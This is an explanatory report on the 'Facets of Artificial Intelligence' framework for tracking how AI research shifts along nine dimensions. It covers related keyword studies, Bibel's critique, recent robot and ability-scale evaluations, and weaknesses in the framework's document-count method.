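# The "Facets of Artificial Intelligence" framework for tracking how AI evolves

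## Why the boundaries of AI were hard to draw

The "Facets of Artificial Intelligence" is a framework for describing artificial intelligence (AI) and tracking how it changes. Users place an AI system, or the whole research field, by degree along nine dimensions called facets, rather than sorting things into AI and not-AI. One facet runs from systems that do a single task to systems that can handle many. Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues (2018) introduced the framework in *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* and applied it to about fifty years of documents about AI.

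Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València wrote the paper with Bao Sheng Loe, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Karina Vold of the University of Cambridge and Peter Flach of the University of Bristol. The Leverhulme Trust supported the work through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Hernández-Orallo made two research stays. Two years before the paper, Hernández-Orallo had published *The Measure of All Minds*, a book on how to evaluate natural and artificial intelligence, and the paper also deals with measurement.

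They wrote the paper for "Evolution of the Contours of AI", a special track at the 2018 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main meetings. In its call for papers, IJCAI asked which topics had moved into the field, which had moved out, and whether these shifts had a rationale or were "mainly sociological phenomena". The contours of AI were also the special theme of the whole conference, but the track attracted few papers. IJCAI's *Preface* (2018) to the proceedings counts 26 papers sent to the track and six accepted, in a year when the conference received 3,470 submissions.

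### Four boxes for definitions of AI

People have asked what AI is since the 1950s. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trace the difficulty of defining it to the word "intelligence". Computer science rests on well-established models of computation, but people hold very different conceptions of intelligence, so the definition of AI has stayed fluid. The researchers start from a table in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It sorts definitions by whether they concern thinking (the process inside the system) or acting (what the system does), and by whether they measure success against human beings or against an ideal standard, which Russell and Norvig call rationality. A rational system does the right thing given what it knows.

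| | Human standard | Ideal standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking** | Thinking humanly | Thinking rationally |
| **Acting** | Acting humanly | Acting rationally |

A psychologist who writes a program to reproduce the steps and mistakes of a person solving a puzzle wants a machine that thinks humanly. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, belongs under acting humanly. Formal logic fits best under thinking rationally. A route planner that finds the shortest road acts rationally, whether or not it reasons as a taxi driver would.

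Some definitions do not fit in a single box. In 1968, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, described AI as the science of making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by" humans. The definition compares machines with humans, so its column is clear, but its row is not. The machine only has to perform the task, which is acting, but a task only qualifies if a person would need intelligence to do it, which is a claim about the person's thinking. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues place the definition somewhere between the top and the bottom of the table and take this as a reason to replace the boxes with degrees.

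Minsky's definition applies one test to people and another to machines, but mixing two tests does not obviously place the definition midway on a scale. Degrees make much more sense for the field as a whole. If two thirds of a year's papers were about techniques and one third about applications, the field would lean two to one towards techniques, and a single category could not show this. In the framework, degrees are mainly used this way, to track whether AI has moved towards thinking or towards acting over the decades.

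### What a boundary is for

The paper gives five reasons for wanting clear criteria. Some are administrative, since conference chairs, journal editors, funders and hiring committees have to decide whether a piece of work is in scope. Policy makers face a similar decision, with more at stake, when they have to specify which systems their AI rules cover.

Researchers and companies also use the terms artificial general intelligence, machine intelligence, cognitive computing, computational intelligence and soft computing, and without some structure it is hard to tell whether these are parts of AI, overlap with it or duplicate it. The boundaries between AI and other fields have blurred too. Machine learning, in which programs improve with data or experience, has taken a larger role in AI, and it is closely tied to statistics, optimisation and probability theory, which researchers did not always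 regard as closely related to AI. Finally, approaches within the field rise and decline, so a description that fitted one decade may not fit the next.

The framework's nine sliding scales suit some of these reasons better than others. An editor or a regulator needs a yes or a no, so someone would still have to choose a cut-off on the scales, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues do not do. The scales suit the last reason best, because they can show an approach becoming more or less prominent in AI without anybody having to decide whether it counts as AI.

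### Earlier maps of the field

Histories of AI recount its problems and progress but do not usually define its boundaries. The authors considered common usage little better as a guide, since fashionable labels such as "big data" are volatile and people have vested interests in them. They also considered a fixed catalogue of subjects, like the one the Association for Computing Machinery maintains for computing, but judged AI too changeable for it. Other researchers had counted keywords instead, and three of these attempts show that the results depend heavily on which documents are counted.

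The broadest study came from geographers. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Global Research on Artificial Intelligence from 1990–2014*, searched two large citation databases for publications with "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords, and analysed 20,715 articles. These came from 2,599 journals and 958 conference proceedings. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues mistakenly describe the study as covering about 20 journals and leaving out conferences. Those 20 are only the most productive journals, and they published 9.5% of the articles.

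Niu and colleagues listed the 30 most frequent keywords, set aside "artificial intelligence", and divided the rest into "methods and models" and "applications". They tracked each keyword over five-year periods. Neural networks came up about three times as often as genetic algorithms, the next method they discuss. The number of articles on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, fell by two thirds between 1990–1994 and 2010–2014.

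Planning, the study of how a machine can work out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, is an important subfield of AI, but it is missing from the list of 30. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues attribute this to keeping only the most frequent terms. The search probably contributed too, because planning specialists writing for each other have little reason to put "artificial intelligence" in their abstracts, unlike an engineer who uses a neural network to predict the strength of concrete.

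The division between applications and methods is also unclear. Words such as "design", "identification" and "prediction" are very vague. Niu and colleagues count knowledge representation as an application but ontologies, which are a way of representing knowledge, as a method. Their text lists multi-agent systems as an application, but the copy of the list in the Facets paper marks them as a method.

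Getting such a list right matters in practice for a conference. Authors who submit a paper to the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) choose keywords from a fixed menu, and these help determine who reviews the paper. Moran, Wallace and Brodley (2014), in *Discovering Better AAAI Keywords via Clustering with Community-sourced Constraints*, objected that a few organisers drew up the menu each year, largely from the previous year's, so it could lag behind the topics of the papers. The menu does change over time. In 2010 it had a main heading for knowledge-based information systems, and "Knowledge-based systems" was still there in 2013 but gone in 2014.

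Moran and colleagues tried to derive the keywords from the papers. They asked seven members of the programme committee which of the twelve keywords of 2013 were too broad, and which pairs belonged together. An algorithm then grouped the abstracts of that year's main-track submissions by similarity of wording, adjusted slightly to reflect the members' answers. Two of the researchers named 18 of the resulting 21 groups by hand and discarded the other three as incoherent. They admitted that the naming took a fair amount of "reading the tea leaves".

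One of the named groups, "planning methods", was the joint third-largest of the 21, with 31 papers. Planning was therefore among the largest subjects on this map of AI but missing from another that covered overlapping years.

Experts also disagreed about where to draw the boundaries. The seven advisers' answers on whether heuristic search and machine learning belonged together were spread evenly over the whole range. When Moran and colleagues asked the wider committee to choose between the old and new keyword lists, 86 people preferred the old one and 84 the new one. More than half of those who explained a vote for the old list said its keywords were more uniform in breadth. The programme chairs finally combined the two lists, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took twelve subject areas from the combined list for a first count of their own.

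In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) analyzed more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three crowd workers to rate each one for relevance to AI and optimism. They found that coverage was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from 2009. Throughout the period, there were two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones.

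For each five-year period, they also identified the newspaper's subject tags most closely associated with AI. These included "space weapons" in the late 1980s, "chess" in the late 1990s, "vacuum cleaners" in the early 2000s and "driverless vehicles" after 2010. The tags are a good record of what newspaper readers saw described as AI, but a poor guide to what researchers were doing, because newspapers cover a topic when it is news. For example, chess stands out most after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov.

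All three studies had to set a boundary before they could start. Niu and colleagues used a search phrase, Moran and colleagues used the decision to submit to AAAI, and Fast and Horvitz used the judgement of crowd workers. Subject keywords also capture only one side of the field, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give as their reason for going beyond them. The keyword "planning", for example, doesn't show whether a paper is theoretical or experimental, or whether it came from a university or a company. Several of the nine facets record these details.

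### Bibel's alternative: recover the original subject

Wolfgang Bibel of Darmstadt University of Technology took the opposite approach in another paper from the same track, *On a Scientific Discipline (Once) Named AI* (2018), arguing that AI's shifting boundaries were a fault to repair. He holds that a discipline is shaped by its subject and methods and by the people who work in it and their interests. In his view, physics has stable boundaries because its subject dominates, whereas the people and their interests have come to dominate AI, so its boundaries follow whatever has recently succeeded in applications.

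Bibel thinks AI has a subject of its own. Physics covers matter and biology covers life, but neither covers sensing, communication, thinking, emotion, consciousness and the like. He sums these up as "informational, psychological and intellectual stuff" and calls their science Intellectics, a name he had proposed decades earlier without success. On his account, the founders of AI meant to answer questions such as how a bee collects nectar and carries it back to the hive, or how a mathematician finds a proof. The computer let them do so by experiment, because a program can simulate both the low-level processes in a nervous system and the functions those processes carry out.

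According to Bibel, the field splintered instead. The first AI boom, in the 1980s, narrowed it to applications, and frustrated researchers left to found cognitive science. Biology, medicine, psychology and philosophy set up their own computational branches. More than half a dozen disciplines now share the subject, so they duplicate one another's work and lack expertise that neighboring disciplines have. His main example is the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro European effort to simulate the brain on a computer. None of its twelve subprojects mentioned AI. Bibel argues that simulated neurons alone explain little, just as watching bits move around inside a computer would not reveal what program it was running. He thinks someone has to recover the program, and that AI researchers are the people to do it.

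Bibel names five areas where AI should reassert itself: brain function, the combination of neural networks with logical reasoning, social conflict, consciousness, and ethics. The case that splintering holds them back is uneven. One of Bibel's referees remarked that brain researchers would welcome it as a breakthrough if AI scientists could extract programs from brain simulations, which suggests that the difficulty of the task is a bigger obstacle than the divisions between departments. On neural networks and logic, Bibel blames poor collaboration between subfields within AI, so sharing a discipline evidently does not guarantee collaboration. Bibel also calls it ridiculous to imagine chemists and biologists taking up the study of electrons, but chemists do study electrons extensively, and this has not harmed physics.

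Bibel proposes persuading the competing disciplines to put the relevant parts of their work under a common umbrella, with an all-embracing conference and corresponding university courses. He does not expect a return to how things were, since the disciplines would not allow it.

Bibel, like Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, complains that people mistake a fashionable part of AI, especially deep learning, for the whole, and rejects popularity as a guide to where the field ends. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues even allow that researchers and their associations may have a duty to shape the landscape of AI actively instead of following trends. They and Bibel disagree about how to handle a boundary that moves. Bibel fixes the boundary by naming a subject for the field, so he can call a departure from that subject a loss. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues let the boundary move and try to measure the movement.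 This doesn't commit them to a view of what AI ought to be, and it produces numbers that others can check.

However, measurement cannot identify the splintering that Bibel complains about. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count documents from AI conferences and from an archive devoted to AI, so they too begin with material that someone has already labelled. If work on consciousness left AI for neuroscience, Bibel would call that splintering, but a count of AI documents would show only that the topic's share had shrunk, as it would if everyone had given up on the problem.

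## The nine facets and what each one separates

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call their dimensions facets because they picture each one as a surface. A line has only two extremes, but some questions about AI have more than two extreme answers. For example, a description of what AI does can concentrate on its techniques, the tasks it solves or the applications people have for it. The researchers picture this facet as a triangle, and a system or a whole field can lie anywhere inside it, close to one extreme or between all three. They call the extremes "edges".

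The edges of a facet would be more accurately called corners. Each edge gets a percentage of the documents, and the percentages always sum to 100%. If half of a year's documents are about techniques, 30% about applications and 20% about tasks, that year is a point in a triangle whose corners are years devoted entirely to one of the three. A facet with two edges is a line, and one with four is a tetrahedron, because three of the four percentages can vary freely. A square would not work for four edges. If academia and government were at opposite corners, a field split evenly between them would sit in the middle, but so would a field split evenly between industry and independent researchers. The term "edges" is harmless, since it does not change the percentages.

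Facets F1 to F5 describe the object of AI, the systems it builds, though they also apply to the field as a whole. F6 to F9 describe the subject, the discipline that builds those systems.

| Facet | Edges | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Functionality | techniques, applications, tasks | how a system works, where people use it, which problems it solves |
| F2 Referent | human, universal | AI defined by what people do or how they think; AI defined by abstract problems or processes |
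| F3 Generality | specific, general | systems for one task; systems or techniques for a wide range |
| F4 Location | integration, distribution | a self-contained system; one spread over many machines or people |
| F5 Embodiment | physical, virtual | systems tied to a body or equipment; software that works in a digital world |
| F6 Paradigm | discrete, continuous, probabilistic | logical or evolutionary combination; numerical optimisation; statistics |
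| F7 Actor | academia, industry, government, independent | who drives and steers the field |
| F8 Character | empirical, theoretical | a field guided by experiments; one guided by theory |
| F9 Nature | technology, engineering, science, philosophy | making products, solving problems, answering questions, asking them |

### Facets that are easy to confuse

The referent facet is about what people compare AI with, and the character facet is about how researchers find things out. Their wording overlaps because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe the universal edge of the referent facet as more "theoretical", which is also the name of an edge of the character facet. Someone who runs a learning program through thousands of computer-generated mazes, without caring how a person would do, takes a universal view and works by experiment, while someone who writes equations for human memory takes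 a human view and works by theory. The keywords blur this distinction because the researchers assigned learning theory and computability to the universal edge, so an increase in theoretical work would also look like a move away from the human reference.

The actor facet covers who does the work, and the nature facet covers what kind of work it is. A company laboratory that investigates why neural networks cope with unfamiliar data is industry on the first facet and science on the second. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expect the two facets to be related, because they think mostly academia cares about scientific and philosophical questions. Keeping the facets separate makes it possible to check this claim about how research is organised. The boundaries between categories in the nature facet are rather loose. A team building a self-driving car is both making a product and solving a problem,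 so it is hard to say whether its work is technology or engineering.

A technique is a method, such as planning or machine learning, while a paradigm is the kind of mathematics behind it. Researchers have taught machines to play Atari games reasonably well with neural networks that learn from rewards, with programs that evolve by variation and selection, and with a mixture of the two. The task is the same in each case, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues consider the paradigm irrelevant to whether something counts as AI. They think it does affect which other fields AI is close to. The more AI relies on gradient descent, which improves a system by many small numerical adjustments, the more it overlaps with optimisation and statistics and the less it has to do with logic.

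A single system can also combine paradigms. A language model learns by gradient descent, a continuous method, and outputs probabilities for the next word, which makes it probabilistic too. Dividing 100% among the edges makes sense for a collection of documents, but there is no obvious way to do it for a language model.

### When does a robot have a navigation skill?

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use navigation to show why generality, location and embodiment matter. Suppose engineers build n systems for n buildings, and each system navigates its own building perfectly. The researchers would not conclude that AI is good at navigation, because each system is narrow. Loading all n programs onto one robot that recognises the building and picks the right program would hardly help, because the robot would get lost in any new building. A better test would use a building that the engineers had not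 prepared for.

A robot that passes this test may still owe its success to subsystems scattered over the Internet, sensors around the building, or even the devices of the people inside. The location facet covers this dependence, which an engineer could investigate by switching the sensors off. If the robot and the building exist only in a computer, the embodiment facet matters too, because the programmer decides how slippery the simulated floor is.

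Location is the hardest of these to settle, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expect it to get harder. Companies increasingly offer AI as online services instead of self-contained systems, and some services depend on people doing part of the work. A well-designed body can make a robot easier to control. Human minds raise the same difficulty. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a mind can include the tools a person thinks with, so a notebook or a digital assistant may be part of it. The researchers suggest that people may have to trace how much each part of a system contributes instead of calling the system autonomous or not, but they don't explain how to trace this.

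### A language model in a humanoid body

The facets date from before large language models, so a system from 2026 is a useful test of them. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Using software that let them write and run code, the models attempted ten household and light industrial tasks, such as walking to a goal, playing a melody on a toy piano and loading a dishwasher.

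For each task, a model had five practice episodes and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and task details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But only five dishes ended up in the rack across 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

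Neither Martínez-Plumed and colleagues nor Artificial Analysis placed this robot on the facets. The placements below are this report's own and use only the five facets that describe systems.

The test's position is fairly clear on functionality and referent. It is near the tasks edge of functionality because it scores ten fixed tasks and leaves the technique to the model. It is near the human edge of referent because the tasks are human chores and the robot's body has a human shape. The scoring is less human, since a dish in the rack counts even if the robot put it there in a strange way.

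On the embodiment facet, the system in this test is virtual because the robot is simulated, but the same model can also control real equipment. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, it succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 valid attempts. These tasks differ too much from the humanoid's for a comparison of scores to show how much harder it is to control a real robot. But the model's place on the embodiment facet evidently depends on what someone connects it to.

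Generality is harder to judge. The new rooms rule out the simplest version of the n-buildings problem, and the models were not purpose-built robot controllers. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that evaluates robot control systems, ranks two language models above every dedicated robot-control architecture. But each model entered the humanoid evaluation with notes and code from practising that task, which is a mild form of n systems for n tasks. Each model's skills were also very uneven. The general edge seems right for the range of things the model can attempt, but much less so for the range it can do reliably.

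Location is the least clear facet. The system could be the language model alone, or the model together with its notes, its code and whatever software turns commands into movements. The choice matters because, in Anthropic's tests, earlier models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. If a ready-made walking program kept the humanoid upright, the language models deserve credit for finding the goal but not for walking. With a real robot, the model may also run on a distant server, which would put the combined system well towards the distribution edge. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes long delays between commands partly to the models' slow thinking and partly to limited Internet speeds.

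### Moving humans from the centre

Of the five facets for systems, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues single out the referent facet as very relevant for the future. They want AI to move away from its human edge and explore a wider "intelligence landscape", in which human intelligence is one region among others. They call this a Copernican view. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems already exceed some human capabilities and will exceed more during this century.
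2. A definition that takes humans as the reference leaves out tasks that humans cannot do, and offers no way to extend the scale past human level.
3. Even below that point, "human-level" is vague. It could mean all tasks or only some, and nobody has settled what an average human is.
4. Solving a task differently from a human is no reason to exclude it from AI.
5. Therefore AI should cover the whole landscape, including systems that solve problems no human can.

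The claim about leaving out superhuman tasks is a good objection to Minsky's definition, which mentions only tasks that people do with intelligence, but a weaker objection to using people as a unit of measurement. Engineers rate engines in horsepower even though no horse could match them. But horsepower is convenient because physicists agree on what power is, and there is no comparable agreement about intelligence.

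The point about solving tasks differently concerns the "AI effect", the tendency to stop regarding something as AI once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues object to this tendency but recognise that it is partly a reaction to specialised solutions. That seems right, because many people had assumed that a machine able to beat a chess champion would be clever in other ways too, and it was reasonable to be less impressed when it wasn't. The generality facet is a more sensible way to express this disappointment, because a chess program can remain part of AI at the facet's specific edge.

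Researchers can stop using humans as the yardstick for AI and still take them into account. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues distinguish human-level AI, which matches people's performance, from human-centred AI, which serves their needs. Human-centred AI prioritises useful applications, takes account of human values and avoids copying bad human behaviour such as gender bias. It may need to resemble people in some applications, but in others it should do different things from people or do the same things very differently.

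The most serious difficulty is that the landscape has no agreed axes. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs a definition. Until it has one, nobody can say how far apart two systems are or where the landscape ends. For example, a pocket calculator does sums faster than any person can, but we can't determine from the Copernican picture alone whether it belongs in the landscape.

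Policymakers also often need to compare AI with humans. A government that wants to know which jobs are at risk has to ask whether a machine can do what the workers do. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten areas of human cognition, each worth 10%. This settles, at least by stipulation, which human and which tasks to use in the comparison. The score can't measure systems beyond that level because it stops at 100%.

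### Do abilities last longer than tasks?

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose abilities as the axes of the landscape. They argue that any list of techniques, tasks or applications will go out of date, whereas perception, learning and planning have always been part of AI. People also recognise intelligence in animals by such abilities, without knowing how they work. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, had already advocated moving from measuring tasks to measuring abilities. Oddly, the 2018 framework calls abilities the true core of the functionality facet but gives them no edge of their own.

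The long history of the word "planning" proves little, because a name can survive while its meaning changes. A better test is whether abilities explain performance on tasks that weren't used to measure them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025), which Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed wrote with 24 others, applies this test to language models. It uses 18 rubrics to rate how much a question demands of whoever answers it. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long it takes to answer. Volume has its own rating because ten easy sums in one question make a mistake more likely without requiring better arithmetic.

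Each rubric runs from 0 to "5 or above". A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved without her seeing may rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

They then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure one ability, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher, and fitted a curve to the success rate at each level. In its standard form the curve is

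P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the demand of the question, k sets how steeply success falls, and a is the model's ability. When d equals a, the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest questions 500 times would drag this percentage below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

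In the resulting profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic, quantities and, more surprisingly, modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these. The ratings also exposed problems with the benchmarks. For example, a civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also required considerable skill in most other areas.

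Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. They also gave the classifier a nineteenth number, for how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with two methods that used the question's wording, one based on a fine-tuned language model and the other on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

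| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From tasks held back | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From benchmarks held back | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The ratings had no advantage on familiar tasks, except better-calibrated probabilities and training that took seconds instead of 300 hours. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar, as one would expect if they capture something that carries over between tasks. But it was very small for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1. On held-out benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.710 for o1 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Some of the predictive power comes from atypicality, volume and guessability, which are not abilities.

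This is good evidence that abilities transfer better than tasks, but only weak evidence that they last longer, since all 15 models were built within a few years using one technology. Zhou and colleagues published the study in *Nature* in April 2026. By then, *Scales++* (2025) had reused the 16 ability and knowledge scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, so the ratings have at least been useful beyond their first experiment.

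The list of abilities is still open to dispute. Zhou and colleagues started from an earlier list of 14 and kept seven that suited language models, subdividing some of them. They consider working memory and processing speed not very informative about AI, but Hendrycks and colleagues include memory and speed among their ten areas. Just six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set, so the data do not determine how finely to divide abilities.

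The scales also cover only text. Zhou and colleagues list robotics and full coverage of navigation among the gaps, so researchers could not use a profile on these scales to explain why models that walked a humanoid to its goal every time never got the laundry into the washing machine.

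## What the document counts showed, and what they could not show

For *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues counted documents from two sources. The first was the papers that the AAAI and IJCAI conferences accepted between 1997 and 2017, which they found through DBLP, an online bibliography of computer science. The second was AITopics, AAAI's online archive of news stories, blog posts, research papers and other material about AI. The archive's oldest documents date from 1905, but the paper's plots start in 1970.

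### From documents to percentages

The researchers matched terms from the documents to categories. For the conference papers, they used the keywords in the proceedings. For AITopics, they used tags, which are strings of text in a document's title, abstract or list of topics. The categories in the first count were the twelve subject areas from AAAI's combined keyword list, such as planning and machine learning. For the functionality facet, the researchers drew up about 30 techniques, 20 applications and 30 tasks, and assigned each of these categories to one edge.

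Suppose the archive contains a news story about a hospital that uses machine learning to read X-rays. The tag "machine learning" would count towards the techniques edge, and a tag such as "hospital" might count towards applications, under health and medicine. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues added up the counts for each year and turned them into shares:

share of an edge = count for that edge / count for all edges of the facet

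Finally, they smoothed the facet results with a moving average, which replaces each year's figure with the mean of that year and its neighbours. If applications had shares of 30%, 45% and 33% in three successive years, a three-year average would give the middle year 36%. Smoothing makes long trends easier to see but spreads any sudden change over several years.

### Which subjects rose and fell

Machine learning was the only one of the twelve subjects that clearly rose in both sources, most steeply in the 2010s. Its coverage among the techniques in AITopics grew roughly four to five times over about 50 years. Knowledge representation declined, and so did heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to find a good solution without trying every possibility. The decline in heuristic search is less certain because the conference data on it were too sparse to calculate a margin of error.

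Among the other subjects, cognitive modelling peaked in the 1990s, when researchers were building programs such as SOAR and ACT-R to reproduce the overall organisation of the human mind. Planning peaked around 2000 and multi-agent systems around 2010. Natural language processing had a low point around 2000, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues connect with a shift from fixed grammatical rules to probabilities.

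These explanations are plausible, but the researchers found them by looking back at what else was happening at the time. For example, they suggest that planning peaked because of a method published in 1998 for machines that cannot observe everything about their situation. The counts show when planning peaked, but any other important event of the late 1990s would fit those counts equally well.

Attention to particular tasks was short-lived. Chess was prominent in the 1980s and 1990s and declined after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Poker and RoboCup, a football competition for robots, each drew attention briefly. Attention to applications was steadier, with only slight trends in health and medicine and in personal assistants.

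### How the facets moved

Seven of the nine facets shifted. Applications grew relative to techniques and tasks, specific systems relative to general ones, and virtual systems relative to physical ones. Continuous methods became more prominent. So did industry, and most of the corresponding decline was in academia. The field also became more empirical and more concerned with technology. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe the direction of these shifts in words but show their size only in plots.

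The document counts showed no overall trend for location or referent. Within the human edge of the referent facet, counts for psychology fell while those for security, privacy and safety rose. Counts for the categories at the universal edge stayed fairly flat.

The researchers attribute the rise of continuous methods to the success of deep learning, and the rise of virtual systems to new software platforms for testing AI. They think the number and variety of applications may explain the trend towards specific systems. They also suggest that the focus on technology may be one reason for current concern about AI safety and governance, because these are harder to handle when the engineering and scientific perspectives are weak. This last guess is reasonable, but the document counts don't test it.

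### A smaller share of a growing field

"At the cost of academia" sounds as if universities were doing less, but shares cannot show this. Here is an example with invented numbers, leaving out independent researchers for simplicity:

| | Items in year 1 | Share in year 1 | Items in year 2 | Share in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 40 | 40% | 80 | 57% |
| Academia | 50 | 50% | 50 | 36% |
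| Government | 10 | 10% | 10 | 7% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | 140 | 100% |

Academia's share falls from 50% to about 36%, although it produces as many items as before. Even if its output had grown to 60 items, its share would have fallen to 40%.

The number of AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index report. A subject whose share of publications halved over those years would still have had about a quarter more papers in 2024 than in 2013. So the "decline" of knowledge representation may only mean that other subjects grew faster.

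### News stories and classic papers

Old and new documents entered AITopics by different routes, a more serious problem that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues do not discuss. To build the historical collection, Buchanan, Eckroth and Smith gathered several thousand titles from well-known sources, chose about 1,850 that they considered especially influential, and found or made online versions of about half (*A Virtual Archive for the History of AI*, 2013). For current material they developed NewsFinder, which searches online periodicals for interesting AI stories to post every day, according to Buchanan's project report on the research grants website Grantome.

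A document from 1975 may therefore be in the archive because experts thought it was influential, and one from 2015 because a program found it in the news. A classic paper is likely to present a technique from a university, while a news story is more likely to be about a particular product that a company has just put to use. If the recent years contain more news, the shares of applications, specific systems, industry and technology will all rise, even if AI has not changed.

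Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write that the shifts in these same four facets, especially since the 2000s, "may be strongly related", but they don't consider that the archive might be what connects them. They also don't report how much of each year's material was news, so it is hard to say how much of the trend the archive accounts for.

The best defence of the document counts is that AITopics and the conference papers show similar trends, even though the conference papers contain no news. But the paper compares the two sources only by eye, and only on the twelve subject areas. Its facet trends come from AITopics alone, so the agreement is good evidence that machine learning rose but not that industry did.

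### Other choices that affect the results

The conference data leave out ICML and NIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, because DBLP had no keywords for them. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reply that AAAI and IJCAI are representative enough for "analysing AI trends proper". This is debatable because machine learning is the subject with the clearest trend, and leaving them out may well have made its rise look smaller. The missing conferences are also large. NeurIPS, as NIPS is now called, had over 26,000 attendees in 2025 according to Stanford HAI, about three times as many as AAAI and IJCAI together.

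The researchers also assigned each category to an edge, and some of their assignments are odd. They put security, privacy and safety at the human edge of the referent facet, but a document about protecting medical records from hackers does not compare AI with humans. If such documents became more common, AI would appear to move towards the human edge even if nobody had changed their mind about what AI is.

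Searching for strings of letters can also produce errors. The word "biological" contains "logic", so with a careless list of tags, a paper about biological evolution could be counted under logic. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues released their data, code and mapping from tags to categories, so others can look for such mistakes or try different assignments. This is a strength of the work, because critics can test most objections to the mapping.

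Finally, the researchers treated the edges of a facet as exclusive. The hospital story belongs to two edges at once, and they do not explain in the paper how they divided such documents. The AI Index shows how much this can matter, because its classifier can also assign several topics to one publication. Stanford HAI puts machine learning at 37% of AI research in 2024, but it also counts about 196,000 machine learning publications out of roughly 258,000 AI publications, which is 76%. The lower figure comes from dividing by the sum of all ten listed topics, where many publications appear more than once, so reading it as the proportion of AI papers that involve machine learning would understate that proportion by about half.

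### Has industry taken over?

Three of the six researchers soon returned to the question of who drives AI, this time using test results. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) analysed about 2,000 results from the website Papers with Code, covering 25 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems). They matched each result to its paper and grouped researchers and institutions into communities based on more than co-authorship.

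Communities were more likely to beat the best existing result if they were hybrid, spanned several institutions and persevered. Hybrid communities included both universities and companies, as AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring service, explains in *AI research* (2021). Communities that included a technology giant such as Google or Microsoft were also more likely to succeed.

This supports the view that industry had become important, but it fits poorly with the idea that industry gained at academia's expense, since universities belonged to the communities most likely to succeed. Separating academia from industry is also a poor way to describe partnerships between them. The benchmark study warns against extrapolating its results beyond popular machine learning benchmarks. AI Watch also points out that very quick progress on a benchmark may be a sign of "overfitting", where researchers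 get better at the test without getting better at the problem it represents.

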